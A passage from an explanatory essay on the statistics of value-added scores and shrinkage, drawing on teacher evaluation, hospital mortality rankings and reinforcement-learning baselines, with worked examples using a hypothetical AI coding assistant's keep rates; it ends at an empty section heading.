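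Noise in individual pupils' scores accounted for an estimated 30 to 60% of the variance in teachers' scores. Lasting differences between teachers made up about half of the rest in elementary schools and about 70% in middle schools. The remainder changed from year to year, and could include shocks that affected a whole class as well as real changes in teaching. Changes in teachers' experience, degrees and training explained less than 1% of this year-to-year variance in elementary schools and 2 to 7% in middle schools.

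About a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year were there again the next, and about a tenth had dropped to the bottom fifth. Averaging over more years made the estimates more reliable. For elementary teachers, reliability was a little under 0.3 with one year of data, 0.45 with two and 0.55 with three. For middle-school teachers, it was a little under 0.4, then 0.56 and 0.66.

The same study estimated how much noise would reduce the benefit of giving tenure only to the top 60% of teachers. If a district knew teachers' true effects, this policy would raise the average tenured teacher's effect by about 0.04 standard deviations of pupils' scores. With noisy scores, that gain is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a district using one year of elementary scores would lose 47% of it, and one using two years would lose about a third. This supports the argument that imperfect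 scores are worth using, since even a score that is mostly noise gives about half of the possible benefit. But McCaffrey and colleagues also doubted that a gain of 0.04 would do much for pupils, even if the scores contained no errors.

A district's average can improve even when many of its teachers are misjudged. In *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, Schochet and Chiang (2010) used formulas and simulations to estimate how often a statistical test would misjudge an upper-elementary teacher when comparing her with the district average. With one year of data, they estimated about a 35% chance of wrongly flagging an average teacher and the same chance of missing a teacher who really differed from the average. With three years, both chances fell to about 25%. Across all the teachers the test could misclassify, the error rates were lower, at about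 20% with one year of data and 10% with three.

Using three years of data instead of one lowers the error rate only from 35% to 25%, because random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Suppose the district puts its cut-off halfway between an average teacher and a weak one. With one year of data, an error rate of 35% means that the cut-off is 0.39 standard errors from each of them. With three years, the standard error shrinks by a factor of 1.73, so the cut-off is 0.67 standard errors away and the error rate is 25%. With ten years, the error rate would still be about 11%, even if the teacher never changed.

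Steady scores alone are not a good reason for evaluators to choose a model. One of the three models in the Florida study had clearly higher year-to-year correlations than the others. McCaffrey and colleagues suspected that it was failing to adjust for lasting differences in which students each teacher taught, which would make its scores steadier but less accurate. They point out that raw class averages, which use no baseline, would probably be very steady.

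### Teachers who seem to make children taller

Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, applied value-added models to pupils' height, which teachers can't affect. New York City's schools measure height every year as part of a fitness check. The researchers ran the usual calculation on records of more than 360,000 fourth and fifth graders, adjusting for last year's height instead of last year's test score. According to the model, fourth graders whose teacher was one standard deviation above average grew an extra 0.22 standard deviations, or about two-thirds of an inch. The equivalent figures were 0.29 for mathematics and 0.26 for English.

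In most of the models, teachers' apparent effects on height were almost unrelated to their effects on test scores. The height effects also didn't persist from one year to the next, with correlations between −0.17 and 0, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for mathematics. Both results are evidence against the explanation that schools give certain teachers children who are about to grow, and that whatever predicts growth also predicts learning. That kind of sorting would have made test-based scores less trustworthy too.

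The remaining explanation is noise. The researchers next tested the simplest kind, chance differences between individual children, by shuffling pupils among teachers at random 499 times and recalculating the effects each time. The shuffled data still produced teacher effects on height, but their standard deviation was only about 0.05, compared with 0.22 in the real classes, so this kind of noise can't fully explain the real result.

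The most likely explanation is a shared shock that affected a whole class in one year but didn't follow the teacher into the next. The study doesn't identify the cause, but one possibility is measurement error. School staff, usually the physical education teacher, measured the children, so a badly set scale or a day when everyone kept their shoes on would have made a whole class look taller. Shuffling breaks up the classes, which removes this kind of error.

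The basic model couldn't detect such shocks because it treated all of a teacher's pupils across years as one large class. When the researchers added a separate term for each class, the spread of teacher effects on height fell to zero. For mathematics and English, it fell from 0.21–0.34 to 0.09–0.20. Teachers still differed in their effects on test scores, but by less than the basic model had estimated.

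In the journal version, *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (2021), Bitler and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. They can't rule out some unobserved sorting of children, though schools did not sort them by the previous year's height. Either way, a single year of data would not have revealed the problem, because separating a teacher's effect from a class shock takes at least two classes. They note that many evaluation systems calculate scores from one year.

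### Hospitals with few patients

Hospitals have a further problem because many of the outcomes people care about are rare. Suppose 4% of patients die after an operation, and the standard deviation of hospitals' true death rates is 1 percentage point. With 100 patients per hospital, the reliability of a death rate is about 21%. Suppose also that 20% of patients have a complication and that hospitals vary by the same proportion, so the standard deviation is 5 points. The same 100 patients then give a reliability of 61%. A hospital needs 384 patients to reach 50% reliability on deaths but only 64 to reach it on complications.

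Surgical data fit this pattern. Krell, Staiger and Dimick (2014), in *Reliability of Surgical Outcomes for Predicting Future Hospital Performance*, write that small numbers of patients and low event rates often keep risk-adjusted surgical outcomes below the usual standards of reliability. They also compared several outcomes, including deaths and complications, and found that the more common ones were more reliable, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical outcomes study sheds new light on hospital performance measures*. Death, the outcome that matters most to patients, may therefore be the least useful for telling hospitals apart.

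Medicare's published measures seem to do much better. Glance, Nerenz and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, compared two successive releases of 28 measures, covering 4,452 hospitals. The median reliability was 0.78, above the 0.7 that the panel reviewing such measures has treated as acceptable. Yet on the typical measure, 43% of hospitals moved to a different quartile from one release to the next, and 70% moved to a different decile.

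The true reliability is probably well below 0.78. The first release covered 2014 to 2017 and the second 2015 to 2018, so measures based on three years of patients had two of those years in common. Even if all hospitals were equally good, the shared patients would produce a correlation of about 0.67. If hospitals treat similar numbers each year and their quality doesn't change, a figure of 0.78 implies a true reliability of only about a third. The rankings would also have moved more if the two releases had used separate patients.

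Across all hospitals, Glance and colleagues found that more hospitals moved to a different quarter of the ranking on the more reliable measures, the opposite of what they had expected. But when they left out hospitals with fewer than 500 cases, the share that moved was about 7 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in reliability. Medicare could hardly adopt this 500-case minimum for public reporting, because it would exclude more than half the hospitals.

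The number of categories mattered more than the reliability of the measure. When the researchers sorted hospitals into only three groups (clearly better than average, clearly worse, and everyone else), 3.8% changed category on the typical measure, partly because 96% of hospitals counted as average. Coarse grading makes fewer mistakes because it doesn't distinguish between most hospitals. That is reasonable for finding the few that need investigating, but not much help to a patient choosing between two nearby ones.

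### How many outcomes a release needs

AI companies can collect far more cases than a school or a hospital, but the differences they are looking for may be small. An outcome that happens with probability p has variance p(1 − p). In the running example, that is 0.09 for easy tasks, with their keep rate of 90%, and 0.25 for hard ones, with their keep rate of 50%. If half the tasks are hard, the variance left after subtracting the baseline is 0.17. Suppose releases' true keep rates, adjusted for difficulty, have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is a variance of 0.0004. If each session with a user produces one outcome, then after n sessions

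reliability = 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.17/n)

One session gives a reliability of 0.2%. Reaching 50% takes 425 sessions, and reaching 90% takes 3,825. By comparison, the middle-school figures imply that 12 pupils would be enough for 50% if there were no class shocks. Teachers differ much more than these releases do, relative to the noise in a single outcome.

Even at 50% reliability, the company would often misjudge releases. Suppose it rejects any release that scores more than 1 point below average. With 425 sessions, it would accept a release that is truly 2 points below average 31% of the time, and reject a truly average one just as often. With 3,825 sessions, both error rates fall to about 7%.

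The margin of error should be based on the number of sessions rather than edits, because edits in the same session share a developer, a project and perhaps a misunderstanding about what the developer wants. If the assistant makes ten edits in each session and the developer either keeps or discards them all, 4,250 edits contain no more information than 425 sessions. A dashboard that treats them as 4,250 separate outcomes will show a margin of error about a third of its true size. In real sessions, the outcomes of edits will usually be only partly correlated, so the margin of error will be understated by less.

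A better baseline can reduce the noise, though knowing the type of task may not help much. Merge rates in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* differed by at most 29 points between types of task, so task type can account for no more than about a tenth of the variance in whether maintainers merge a given request. The rest reflects the quality of the change, the project, the maintainer and luck. In the running example, task difficulty accounts for 19% of the variance, so the example, if anything, overstates how much a baseline can explain.

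Measuring rare outcomes reliably takes more sessions, just as it takes more patients in hospitals. If 1% of sessions end in a complaint and the true complaint rates of releases have a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, each release needs nearly 1,600 sessions to reach a reliability of 50%.

Shared shocks can matter even when the company has millions of sessions. Suppose it offers each release to all its users for one week, and events such as a public holiday or an outage at a popular code-hosting service shift the weekly keep rate with a standard deviation of 1 point. These shocks add 0.0001 to the noise variance however many sessions there are, so one week's data can be at most 80% reliable (0.0004 ÷ 0.0005). The company needs at least three weeks of data to reach 90%, and four weeks raise the limit to 94%.

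It can avoid most of this delay by running an A/B test of both releases in the same week. The holiday then affects both keep rates, and if it affects them equally, it cancels out of the difference. A shock to only one release, such as a fault in the servers running it, does not cancel out. Schools can't easily do the same for class shocks, because two teachers don't share a class.

An A/B test still needs many sessions. The 2.28% rise in persisting edits in Cursor's test of Composer would be a gain of 1.6 percentage points if it was a relative change and the starting rate was 70%, as in the running example. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance threshold, a company would need about 13,000 sessions with each version, or about 10,500 if it also adjusted for task difficulty. A company with a popular product could collect these quickly.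 But if Cursor compared each five-hourly version with the previous one instead of running them side by side, the sessions would also differ in time of day and in where the users were.

### Why training can use signals too weak for a verdict

Individual edits probably differ in quality more than releases do, since each release averages over good and bad edits. Suppose that on tasks of the same difficulty, edits' true chances of being kept have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, or a variance of 0.01. The total variance of a single outcome is 0.17, so the reliability of one outcome as a measure of that edit's quality is 0.01/0.17, or about 6%.

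Suppose two edits on hard tasks have a 60% and a 40% chance of being kept. Developers will keep both or delete both 48% of the time, and the outcomes won't separate them. When the outcomes differ, the worse edit will be the one kept 31% of the time. To reach 50% reliability, 16 developers would have to receive the same edit for the same task and decide independently whether to keep it.

Training can work even when the scores for individual edits are unreliable, because it changes the model's general habits. Suppose edits that follow the project's existing naming style are 2 points more likely to be kept, and that the model follows the style about half the time. 20,000 sessions would then include roughly 10,000 edits of each kind. The difference between their average residuals would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a 2-point advantage would be easy to detect. A policy gradient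 doesn't calculate this difference explicitly, but the sum of its updates has much the same effect.

Weekly shocks do less harm here than to a release's score. If a holiday lowers the keep rate for every edit that week, it affects both styles, so the comparison between them still holds. But adding up many updates removes only errors that differ from one edit to the next. If developers regularly overlook a certain kind of bug, they will keep those edits week after week, and more data will make the model more likely to repeat the bug.

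## What shrinkage does to noisy scores

An analyst can adjust a noisy score by multiplying its distance from the average by its reliability, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose one release of the coding assistant scores 5 points above average on 425 sessions, and another scores 3 points above average on 3,825. As calculated earlier, a score's reliability is 50% with 425 sessions and 90% with 3,825. The adjusted scores are 2.5 and 2.7 points above average, so the release with the lower raw score comes out slightly ahead.

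Shrinkage works because very high scores are usually partly due to luck. A score of +5 on 425 sessions could come from a release that is truly 5 points better than average, or from one that is 2 points better and had a lucky run. Releases that are 2 points better are much more common, so +2.5 is a better guess than +5.

### Empirical Bayes

To calculate a reliability, the analyst needs to know how much the units truly differ, which nobody can observe directly. Empirical Bayes estimates the size of these differences from all the units' scores together. *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* (Walters, 2024) describes the method in three steps.

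The analyst first calculates a score and a standard error for each unit. She then takes the variance of the scores and subtracts the average squared standard error, which is the variance that noise alone would produce. For example, if 40 releases with 425 sessions each have scores with a variance of 8, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, noise accounts for 4 and true differences for the other 4. The standard deviation of true quality is therefore about 2 points. Finally, she shrinks each score:

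shrunken score = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Value-added scores average zero, so the last term drops out. The method is Bayesian because it combines evidence about one unit with a prior expectation, and empirical because that expectation comes from data on all the units.

A shrunken score is still uncertain. In the opening example, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 1.4 points for the release with 425 sessions and 0.6 points for the one with 3,825. The release at +2.7 has only about a 55% chance of really being better than the one at +2.5.

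Shrunken scores also vary less than the units' true quality. The 40 releases have a standard deviation of 2.8 points in their raw scores, 2 in their true quality and only 1.4 in their shrunken scores. This can distort comparisons between groups. If one training method's releases are truly 2 points better on average than another's, shrinking them all towards a common average at 50% reliability reduces the gap to 1 point. Walters advises using raw scores when trying to explain quality, and shrunken scores when using quality to explain something else.

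### James and Stein's result

The calculation so far assumes that true quality follows a bell curve. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinkage can help without this assumption. Their theorem covers three or more units whose scores have equal, normally distributed noise. Pulling every score towards a fixed number, by an amount that depends on how widely the scores scatter around it, gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving the scores alone, whatever the units' true values are. Many statisticians found this hard to accept, because a unit's own score seems the obvious estimate of its quality.

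With J units, a standard error of s and a target of zero, James and Stein multiply each score by

1 − (J − 2) × s² / (sum of squared scores)

For example, five releases score +5, +1, 0, −2 and −4, each with a standard error of 2 points. The squared scores add up to 46, so the multiplier is 1 − 3 × 4/46, or 0.74, and +5 becomes +3.7. When all the scores are far from zero, the multiplier is close to 1, so a badly chosen target barely changes them.

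The theorem guarantees a lower total error, but not a lower error for every unit. At 50% reliability, shrinkage cuts the typical error for a truly average release from 2 points to 1, but raises it from 2 points to 3.2 for a release that is truly 6 points better than average. Shrinkage reduces the typical error for releases whose true quality is within about 3.5 points of average, which make up 92% of releases in the example. A company that wants good estimates overall should therefore accept shrinkage. An outstanding teacher has less reason to accept it, because it makes her score less accurate.

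Whether to shrink therefore depends on whether anyone cares about the total error. Walters recalls a deliberately absurd example from Herbert Robbins, who pioneered empirical Bayes in the 1950s. Robbins imagined shrinking together measurements of a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star, where no decision depends on the total error. Total error does matter for many decisions about similar units. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) notes that car insurers have long used shrinkage to estimate accident rates for small categories of driver. The US government uses it to estimate poverty in small areas when allocating billions of dollars in school aid.

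### Keeping a unit's own noise out of its prediction

A shrunken score predicts how a unit will do with new cases, so an analyst can test it against outcomes, but only on cases that weren't used to compute it. For releases with 425 sessions each, a 1-point difference in shrunken scores should go with a 1-point difference in new sessions. In the original sessions it goes with a 2-point difference, because each raw score is twice the shrunken one. Even if all the releases were equally good, their raw scores would match the original sessions perfectly, because both contain the same luck.

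Chetty and colleagues avoid this by predicting a teacher's results in each year only from her classes in other years, so a lucky class can't raise both the prediction and the outcome used to test it.

The extra weight they give to recent classes comes from the shrinkage itself. When they predict a teacher's score from a single other class, they multiply that class's score by the correlation between classes the same number of years apart. Suppose an elementary mathematics class beats its baseline by 0.20 standard deviations. The correlations given earlier were 0.43 for classes one year apart and 0.25 for classes seven years apart, so the prediction for the same teacher is +0.09 one year later and +0.05 seven years later.

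### Lasting bias survives shrinkage

Shrinkage doesn't remove lasting assignment bias. The bias also leads the analyst to shrink too little, because empirical Bayes treats every lasting difference between units as a difference in quality. Suppose assignment bias has a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as true quality, and is unrelated to it. The lasting variance is then 8 instead of 4. With 425 sessions, the analyst would multiply each score by 8/12, or 67%, although the best multiplier is 4/12, or 33%.

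Random assignment can be used to correct this bias. Walters shows how to combine a precise but biased estimate with an unbiased but noisy one. Suppose that for each release the company has a score from millions of ordinary sessions, with the bias just described, and a score from a small A/B test, with a standard error of 2 points. The best estimate is one-third of the ordinary score plus one-third of the A/B score. A release that scores +4 in ordinary use and +1 in the test gets about +1.7. The typical error is 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 from either source alone. However, the company needs both scores for many releases before it can estimate the size of the bias.

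### The dispute over small hospitals

Shrinkage changes scores most for units with little data, so the choice of what to shrink towards matters most for them. Medicare's public website Hospital Compare shrank each hospital's death rate towards the national average. Ash and colleagues explain that some adjustment was necessary because a hospital that treats two heart-attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, whereas the national rate was about 16% and hardly any hospital's true rate would fall outside the range of 5 to 25%. In 2006 the median hospital treated only 15 Medicare heart-attack patients, and a quarter treated fewer than 5.

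In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) objected to the value toward which the model shrinks hospitals' scores. Using records of 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals, they concluded that the model understated how poorly low-volume hospitals typically perform.

For example, suppose 1,000 small hospitals each have 10 patients and a true death rate of 20%. If hospitals' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability of each small hospital's rate is about 3%. The model therefore estimates an average rate of about 16.1% for these hospitals, or roughly 1,610 deaths among the 10,000 patients, when about 2,000 will die. The error is obvious in the combined figures, though nobody could detect it from one hospital's 10 patients.

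*Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) calls the real model's finding that small hospitals have average risk "a mistake", rather than a discovery or an assumption, because small hospitals as a group had death rates well above the national average. The remedy is to shrink each hospital's estimated death rate towards the average for hospitals of similar size.

Ash and colleagues, a committee of six statisticians advising Medicare, defended shrinkage itself. They argued that if hospitals truly differ only a little, their published rates should too. They agreed that evaluating targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics should be a top priority for Medicare, but they were wary of using patient volume. A hospital may give worse care because it gets little practice, but it may also have few patients because of poor care in the past. Some small hospitals are also very good,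 and a low target would be unfair to them. The committee thought that volume from earlier years would probably be safe to use, and that other characteristics, such as rural location, could help identify the good small hospitals.

Both sides agreed that volume should not affect the baseline number of deaths. If it did, the model would compare small hospitals only with each other, and their higher death rates would look normal.

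Silber and colleagues have the better argument about prediction, since the model's forecasts for small hospitals were too low as a group. But a better forecast isn't always a fair basis for a penalty. A patient choosing a hospital can reasonably consider how similar hospitals perform. If Medicare cut a hospital's payments because of the same estimate, it would be punishing that hospital mostly for deaths at other hospitals.

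### When precision is related to quality

Small hospitals are one case of a wider problem. Ordinary shrinkage assumes that a unit's quality is unrelated to how precisely it can be measured, but Walters gives several reasons why the two may be linked. Better teachers usually have more years of data, because teachers improve with experience and weaker ones tend to leave sooner. Better hospitals attract more patients, which also makes their quality easier to measure precisely.

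The spread of true quality can also vary with the precision of the scores. Suppose the company tries its experimental releases on only 425 sessions each, and their true quality has a standard deviation of 6 points. The reliability of an experimental release's score is then 36/(36 + 4), or 90%, so its +5 should shrink only to +4.5. Established releases still have a standard deviation of 2 points and 3,825 sessions each, so their reliability is also 90% and +3 still becomes +2.7. The experimental release is therefore ahead, but ordinary shrinkage would have ranked it behind.

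An analyst can check for this by testing whether the average or the spread of scores, after subtracting noise, changes with the standard error. If it does, she can use Chen's (2023) method, which Walters also describes, to estimate a separate average and spread for each level of precision.

### Rankings and cut-offs

Even a well-shrunken score may not be the right number to act on. Walters considers an official who has to pick out schools that fall below some standard. She should act on a school when the probability that it is below the standard is at least

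1 / (1 + c)

where c is the cost of missing a poor school divided by the cost of wrongly picking a good one.

Suppose the coding company wants to withdraw releases that are truly more than 1 point below average. Two releases both have a shrunken score of −1.8, one from 425 sessions and the other from 3,825. The probability that a release is truly more than 1 point below average is 71% for the first and 90% for the second. If withdrawing a good release is four times as harmful as keeping a bad one, the company should withdraw a release only when this probability is above 80%, so it should withdraw only the second.

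If keeping a bad release is instead four times as bad as withdrawing a good one, the company should withdraw any release with more than a 20% chance of being below the standard. That includes even a release with a shrunken score of 0 if it has only 425 sessions, because its chance is 24%. With 3,825 sessions the chance is 6%, and the release can stay. A single ranked list can't serve both purposes, and Walters adds that sorting units by shrunken score is not generally the best way to show their relative ranks.

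### Shrinking the baseline in training

Reinforcement learning has its own problem with small samples. A baseline averaged from only a few attempts at a problem is noisy, so Zeng and colleagues shrink it towards the average for the whole batch of prompts. The baseline for each response is

b = (1 − λ) × (average reward of the other responses to this prompt) + λ × (average reward on the other prompts)

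and the best weight is

λ = (n − 1)/n × v/(s + v)

Here n is the number of prompts in the batch, and s is the variance of the prompts' true average rewards. The noise variance v is the average variance of rewards within a prompt, divided by the number of other responses to the same prompt.

In an example batch of 64 prompts with four responses each, the model gets 60% of answers right, and each right answer earns a reward of 1. The reward variance is 0.18 within prompts and 0.06 between them, so v = 0.18/3 = 0.06 and λ is just under one half. If the other three answers to a prompt are all right, the usual baseline is 1, and a fourth right answer scores 1 − 1 = 0. The shrunken baseline is about 0.8, so the fourth right answer scores about +0.2. This is reasonable because three right answers are weak evidence that the model always solves the problem.

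In this example, shrinkage halves the baseline's average squared error, from 0.06 to 0.03. The noise in training, measured here as the average squared difference between reward and baseline, falls by only about an eighth, from 0.24 to 0.21, because most of it comes from the rewards.

In practice, the trainer has to estimate λ. Zeng and colleagues estimate s from the spread of the prompts' average rewards, but they don't subtract the noise, as the second step of empirical Bayes does. In the example, this would give a weight of about 0.30 instead of 0.49. The difference does little harm, because the baseline's squared error would still be about 42% lower than with no shrinkage. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (Yu, Kothawade and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar baseline to train a program that adjusts an image generator's settings, and it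 does subtract the noise.

The baseline must also be independent of the response it judges, for much the same reason that Chetty and colleagues leave out a year. If a response's own reward enters its baseline, a good answer raises the baseline it is compared with. Zeng and colleagues therefore leave the response out of its prompt's average, and leave the whole prompt out of both the batch average and the estimate of λ. This keeps the expected direction of learning correct. Yu and colleagues leave the response out of both averages but use every reward to estimate the weight, so a little of the response's own noise still enters its baseline, though less in larger batches.

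In their most careful comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained a small model on grade-school maths problems, with five runs for each type of baseline. The table shows the average final accuracy.

| Responses per prompt | Batch average only | Prompt average only | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.2% | 54.5% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 56.1% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 58.3% | 58.9% |

Shrinkage beat the prompt average by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Based on the variation between runs, each gain is only 1.4 to 2.3 times its standard error, but the average gain is more than three times its standard error, so the effect is probably real, though small. The gains were larger on some other tasks, reaching 15% on one logic puzzle.

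Zeng and colleagues also tested why shrinkage works by generating at least 128 responses per prompt, enough to estimate the true average rewards and the true gradient accurately. With two, four and eight responses per prompt, shrinkage cut the baseline's squared error by 39%, 25% and 13%, and the gradient's by 12.5%, 8.6% and 5.7%. As the theory predicts, the benefit is largest with few responses, and the gradient improves less than the baseline.

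A school district shrinks the teacher's score, the quantity it wants to estimate, while Zeng and colleagues shrink only the baseline and leave the reward alone. The objection about small hospitals therefore has much less force in AI training. Shrinkage gives an unusually hard prompt a baseline that is too high, but this only adds noise.

A coding assistant in normal use gives only one response per prompt, so there is no prompt average to shrink. The company could instead shrink each customer's average residual from earlier sessions. Suppose customers' keep rates, adjusted for task difficulty, have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise in a single outcome has a variance of 0.17. For a customer with 17 earlier sessions, the best baseline is halfway between the customer's own record and the usual keep rate for that kind of task.

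Shrinking the rewards as well would change what the model learns only if some rewards were more reliable than others. If all were equally reliable, shrinkage might halve every reward, which would also halve the baselines. Each update would then point in the same direction but be half as long, and the trainer could undo this by doubling the step size. Suppose instead that each reward is the average verdict of 16 developers on some tasks and the verdict of one developer on others. By the earlier figures, the reliabilities are about 50% and 6%, so shrinkage would multiply the weight of the 16-developer tasks, relative to the others, by about eight. This reduces noise, but it also favours whatever works on the tasks with the most reliable outcomes. If long, difficult jobs have the noisiest outcomes, the model will learn least from them.

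## Whether prior scores correct for who teaches whom

Neither more data nor shrinkage removes lasting bias caused by how pupils are assigned to teachers, so a teacher's score can only be as fair as its baseline. In schools the baseline is based mainly on pupils' earlier test scores, so the dispute is about whether those scores reflect enough of what principals consider when they form classes.

### A test based on an impossible effect

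Rothstein's *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* found that fifth-grade teachers appeared to affect their pupils' fourth-grade gains. Since that is impossible, something other than teaching must explain the link, most likely how schools assigned pupils to classes.

Rothstein started with 60,740 North Carolina pupils who were in fifth grade in 2000–01. He first used a simple model that measures each teacher's effect by her pupils' average gain since the previous year's test, compared with other classes in the same school. Fifth-grade teachers' estimated effects on fifth-grade gains had a standard deviation of 0.15 in mathematics and 0.11 in reading, where 1 is the standard deviation of pupils' scores. When he replaced fifth-grade gains with fourth-grade gains, which these teachers could not have affected, their estimated effects still had a standard deviation of 0.08 in each subject.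 Both sets of figures exclude chance differences between pupils. The estimated effects on fourth-grade gains grew when he adjusted for each pupil's fourth-grade teacher, so they didn't arise simply because good fourth-grade teachers passed their classes on to particular colleagues.

Sorting of this kind does harm mainly because pupils who gained more than expected in fourth grade tended to gain less than expected in fifth, with a correlation of −0.38 in mathematics. Suppose a teacher receives a class whose fourth-grade gains were 0.10 above expectation. If gains vary equally in both years, the class will probably fall about 0.04 short of expectation in fifth grade even if the teacher is average, and the gain model will count the shortfall against her.

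Economists more often use a model that adjusts for the previous year's score, which allows for some of this reversal. Fifth-grade teachers still predicted fourth-grade gains in that model, but after Rothstein adjusted for fourth-grade teachers, only the reading result was too strong to be chance. He also tested a model that gives each pupil a personal rate of growth. That model is fair only if schools assign classrooms using the same fixed information about a child every year, as if principals had chosen all of the child's classrooms before kindergarten, and the data contradicted that assumption too.

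Rothstein tested how much sorting mattered by comparing the gain and prior-score models with a model whose baseline also included earlier teachers and test scores back to the start of third grade. The standard deviation of the gain model's errors was more than a third of the standard deviation of the estimated teacher effects, and the prior-score model's errors were somewhat smaller. This comparison covers only sorting on recorded facts. To account for unrecorded facts as well, he assumed that they influence assignments in proportion to how well they predict achievement. He estimated that this would likely bring that ratio to 50 to 75% for the gain model and perhaps half that for the prior-score model.

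### How the test can mislead

Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, replied that a model can fail the test without being biased. They simulated 200 schools with four teachers each and 20 pupils per teacher, so they knew every teacher's true effect. They checked whether fifth-grade teachers appeared to predict third-grade scores after adjusting for fourth-grade scores.

In one simulation, schools formed fifth-grade classes partly from third-grade scores. This is realistic because spring test results often arrive in autumn, after principals have formed the classes. The model failed the test badly, with a statistic of 8.34 when anything above 1.11 counts as significant. Yet its estimates of fifth-grade teachers' effects had a correlation of 0.99 with the true effects after allowing for noise. The estimates were accurate because third-grade scores affected fifth-grade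 results only through fourth-grade scores, which were already in the baseline. The impossible effects were also more than twice as large as the estimated real ones, so their size is a poor guide to the size of any bias.

The model can also fail if schools keep some classmates together from year to year, or if the adjustment for prior scores is linear but the relationship is curved. The model failed even when schools grouped pupils by their previous classroom and then assigned teachers to the groups at random.

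The test can also miss real bias. Goldhaber and Chaplin added a hidden factor that affected both class placement and fifth-grade achievement but was unrelated to earlier scores. The model passed the test, although the correlation between estimated and true effects had fallen to 0.60.

They accept that Rothstein's reversing gains, combined with sorting, imply some bias. The bias was tiny in their simulation of that case, with a correlation of 0.99, but this result depends on the sizes they assumed. Rothstein's test therefore shows that schools sort pupils in ways that a simple baseline doesn't describe, but not how much this distorts teachers' scores.

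### Random assignment

A more direct check is to assign pupils at random and test the predictions. Economists have distrusted estimates made without random assignment since 1986, when Robert LaLonde compared them with the results of a randomised trial of job training and found large differences. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, argue that such estimates are more likely to work in schools, because school records may contain the same facts the principal used to assign pupils to teachers, whereas researchers rarely know why someone chose a training course. A child's motivation may affect learning, but if the principal can't see it either, it adds noise to teachers' scores rather than bias.

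The researchers compare teachers' shrunken scores from earlier years with results under random assignment. If each 1-point difference in scores goes with a 1-point difference in results, the slope is 1 and there is no forecast bias. Suppose differences between releases in the coding company's A/B tests are typically 85% of those predicted by shrunken scores from ordinary use. The forecast bias is then 15%, and if the scores predict a 2-point gap between two releases, an A/B test of them should show a gap of about 1.7 points.

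Bacher-Hicks and colleagues describe two experiments of this type in schools. In the first, by Kane and Staiger (2008), principals in Los Angeles drew up class lists for 78 pairs of teachers, each pair in the same grade and school, and the researchers randomly assigned the lists within each pair. The Measures of Effective Teaching project did the same with 1,591 teachers in six districts, using results from 2009–10 to predict those of 2010–11. Neither experiment showed significant forecast bias. The margin of error was 35% of the predicted effect in the Los Angeles experiment and 20% in the larger one.

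Other researchers think the experiments were less precise than this. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, puts their standard errors at 0.2 or more, which makes the margin of error at least 40%. Chetty and colleagues say some of the results are compatible with forecast bias of up to 50%, which they attribute to small samples and to pupils not always staying with the teacher they were randomly assigned. The experiments are good evidence that teachers' scores contain a real effect, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a negligible bias from a fairly serious one.

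They also provide little evidence about comparisons between schools. In a 2013 experiment that Bacher-Hicks and colleagues describe, researchers paid high-scoring teachers to move to low-income schools and randomly chose which volunteer schools would receive them. Achievement rose in elementary schools but not in middle schools. The researchers didn't test whether it rose by as much as the scores predicted.

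### Teachers who change schools or grades

Chetty and colleagues obtained a more precise estimate from ordinary staff changes in New York City. About 30% of teachers there moved to another grade in the same school the following year, and about 12% left the school. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and a new teacher's predicted effect is 0.3 higher than that of the teacher she replaces. The grade's average score should then rise by 0.1. Because the average covers all three classes, it doesn't matter which pupils the principal assigns to the new teacher.

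The design assumes that the grade's pupils don't become stronger or weaker when its teachers do. Chetty and colleagues thought this reasonable, since few families move because one teacher has left. They again excluded data from both of the years they were comparing when they predicted each teacher's value-added.

When a teacher from the top 5% arrived, pupils' average gain in that grade rose by 0.035, close to the predicted 0.042. Across all staff changes the slope was 0.974, so forecast bias was 2.6%, with an upper bound of 9.1%. They then repeated the calculation with different baselines:

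| Facts included in the baseline | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Full set | 2.6% |
| Prior scores of the pupil, class and school | 3.8% |
| Pupil's own prior scores in both subjects | 4.8% |
| Pupil's own prior score in the same subject | 10.2% |
| Full set except prior scores | 45.4% |
| Grade and year only | about 66% |

Prior scores account for most of the correction. When a baseline included ethnicity, language, special education and class size but no test scores, nearly half of the difference it predicted between teachers was bias. Adding those facts to a baseline that already included the pupil's own prior scores reduced the bias by only about 2 percentage points.

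Chetty and colleagues also checked for sorting on facts the school district didn't have. They used tax records to find parents' income, marital status, home ownership, retirement saving and the mother's age at the child's birth. Leaving these out of the baseline caused forecast bias of at most 0.3%. Children from richer families had slightly better teachers on average, but the connection disappeared after adjusting for the previous year's test score.

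They found, as Rothstein had, that students were grouped by older test scores, but leaving those scores out caused forecast bias of at most 2.6%. Rothstein had told them in correspondence that his earlier findings were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias, and that he worried about sorting on things the records don't show. They used staff changes to try to settle whether such sorting caused bias.

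### The dispute over staff changes

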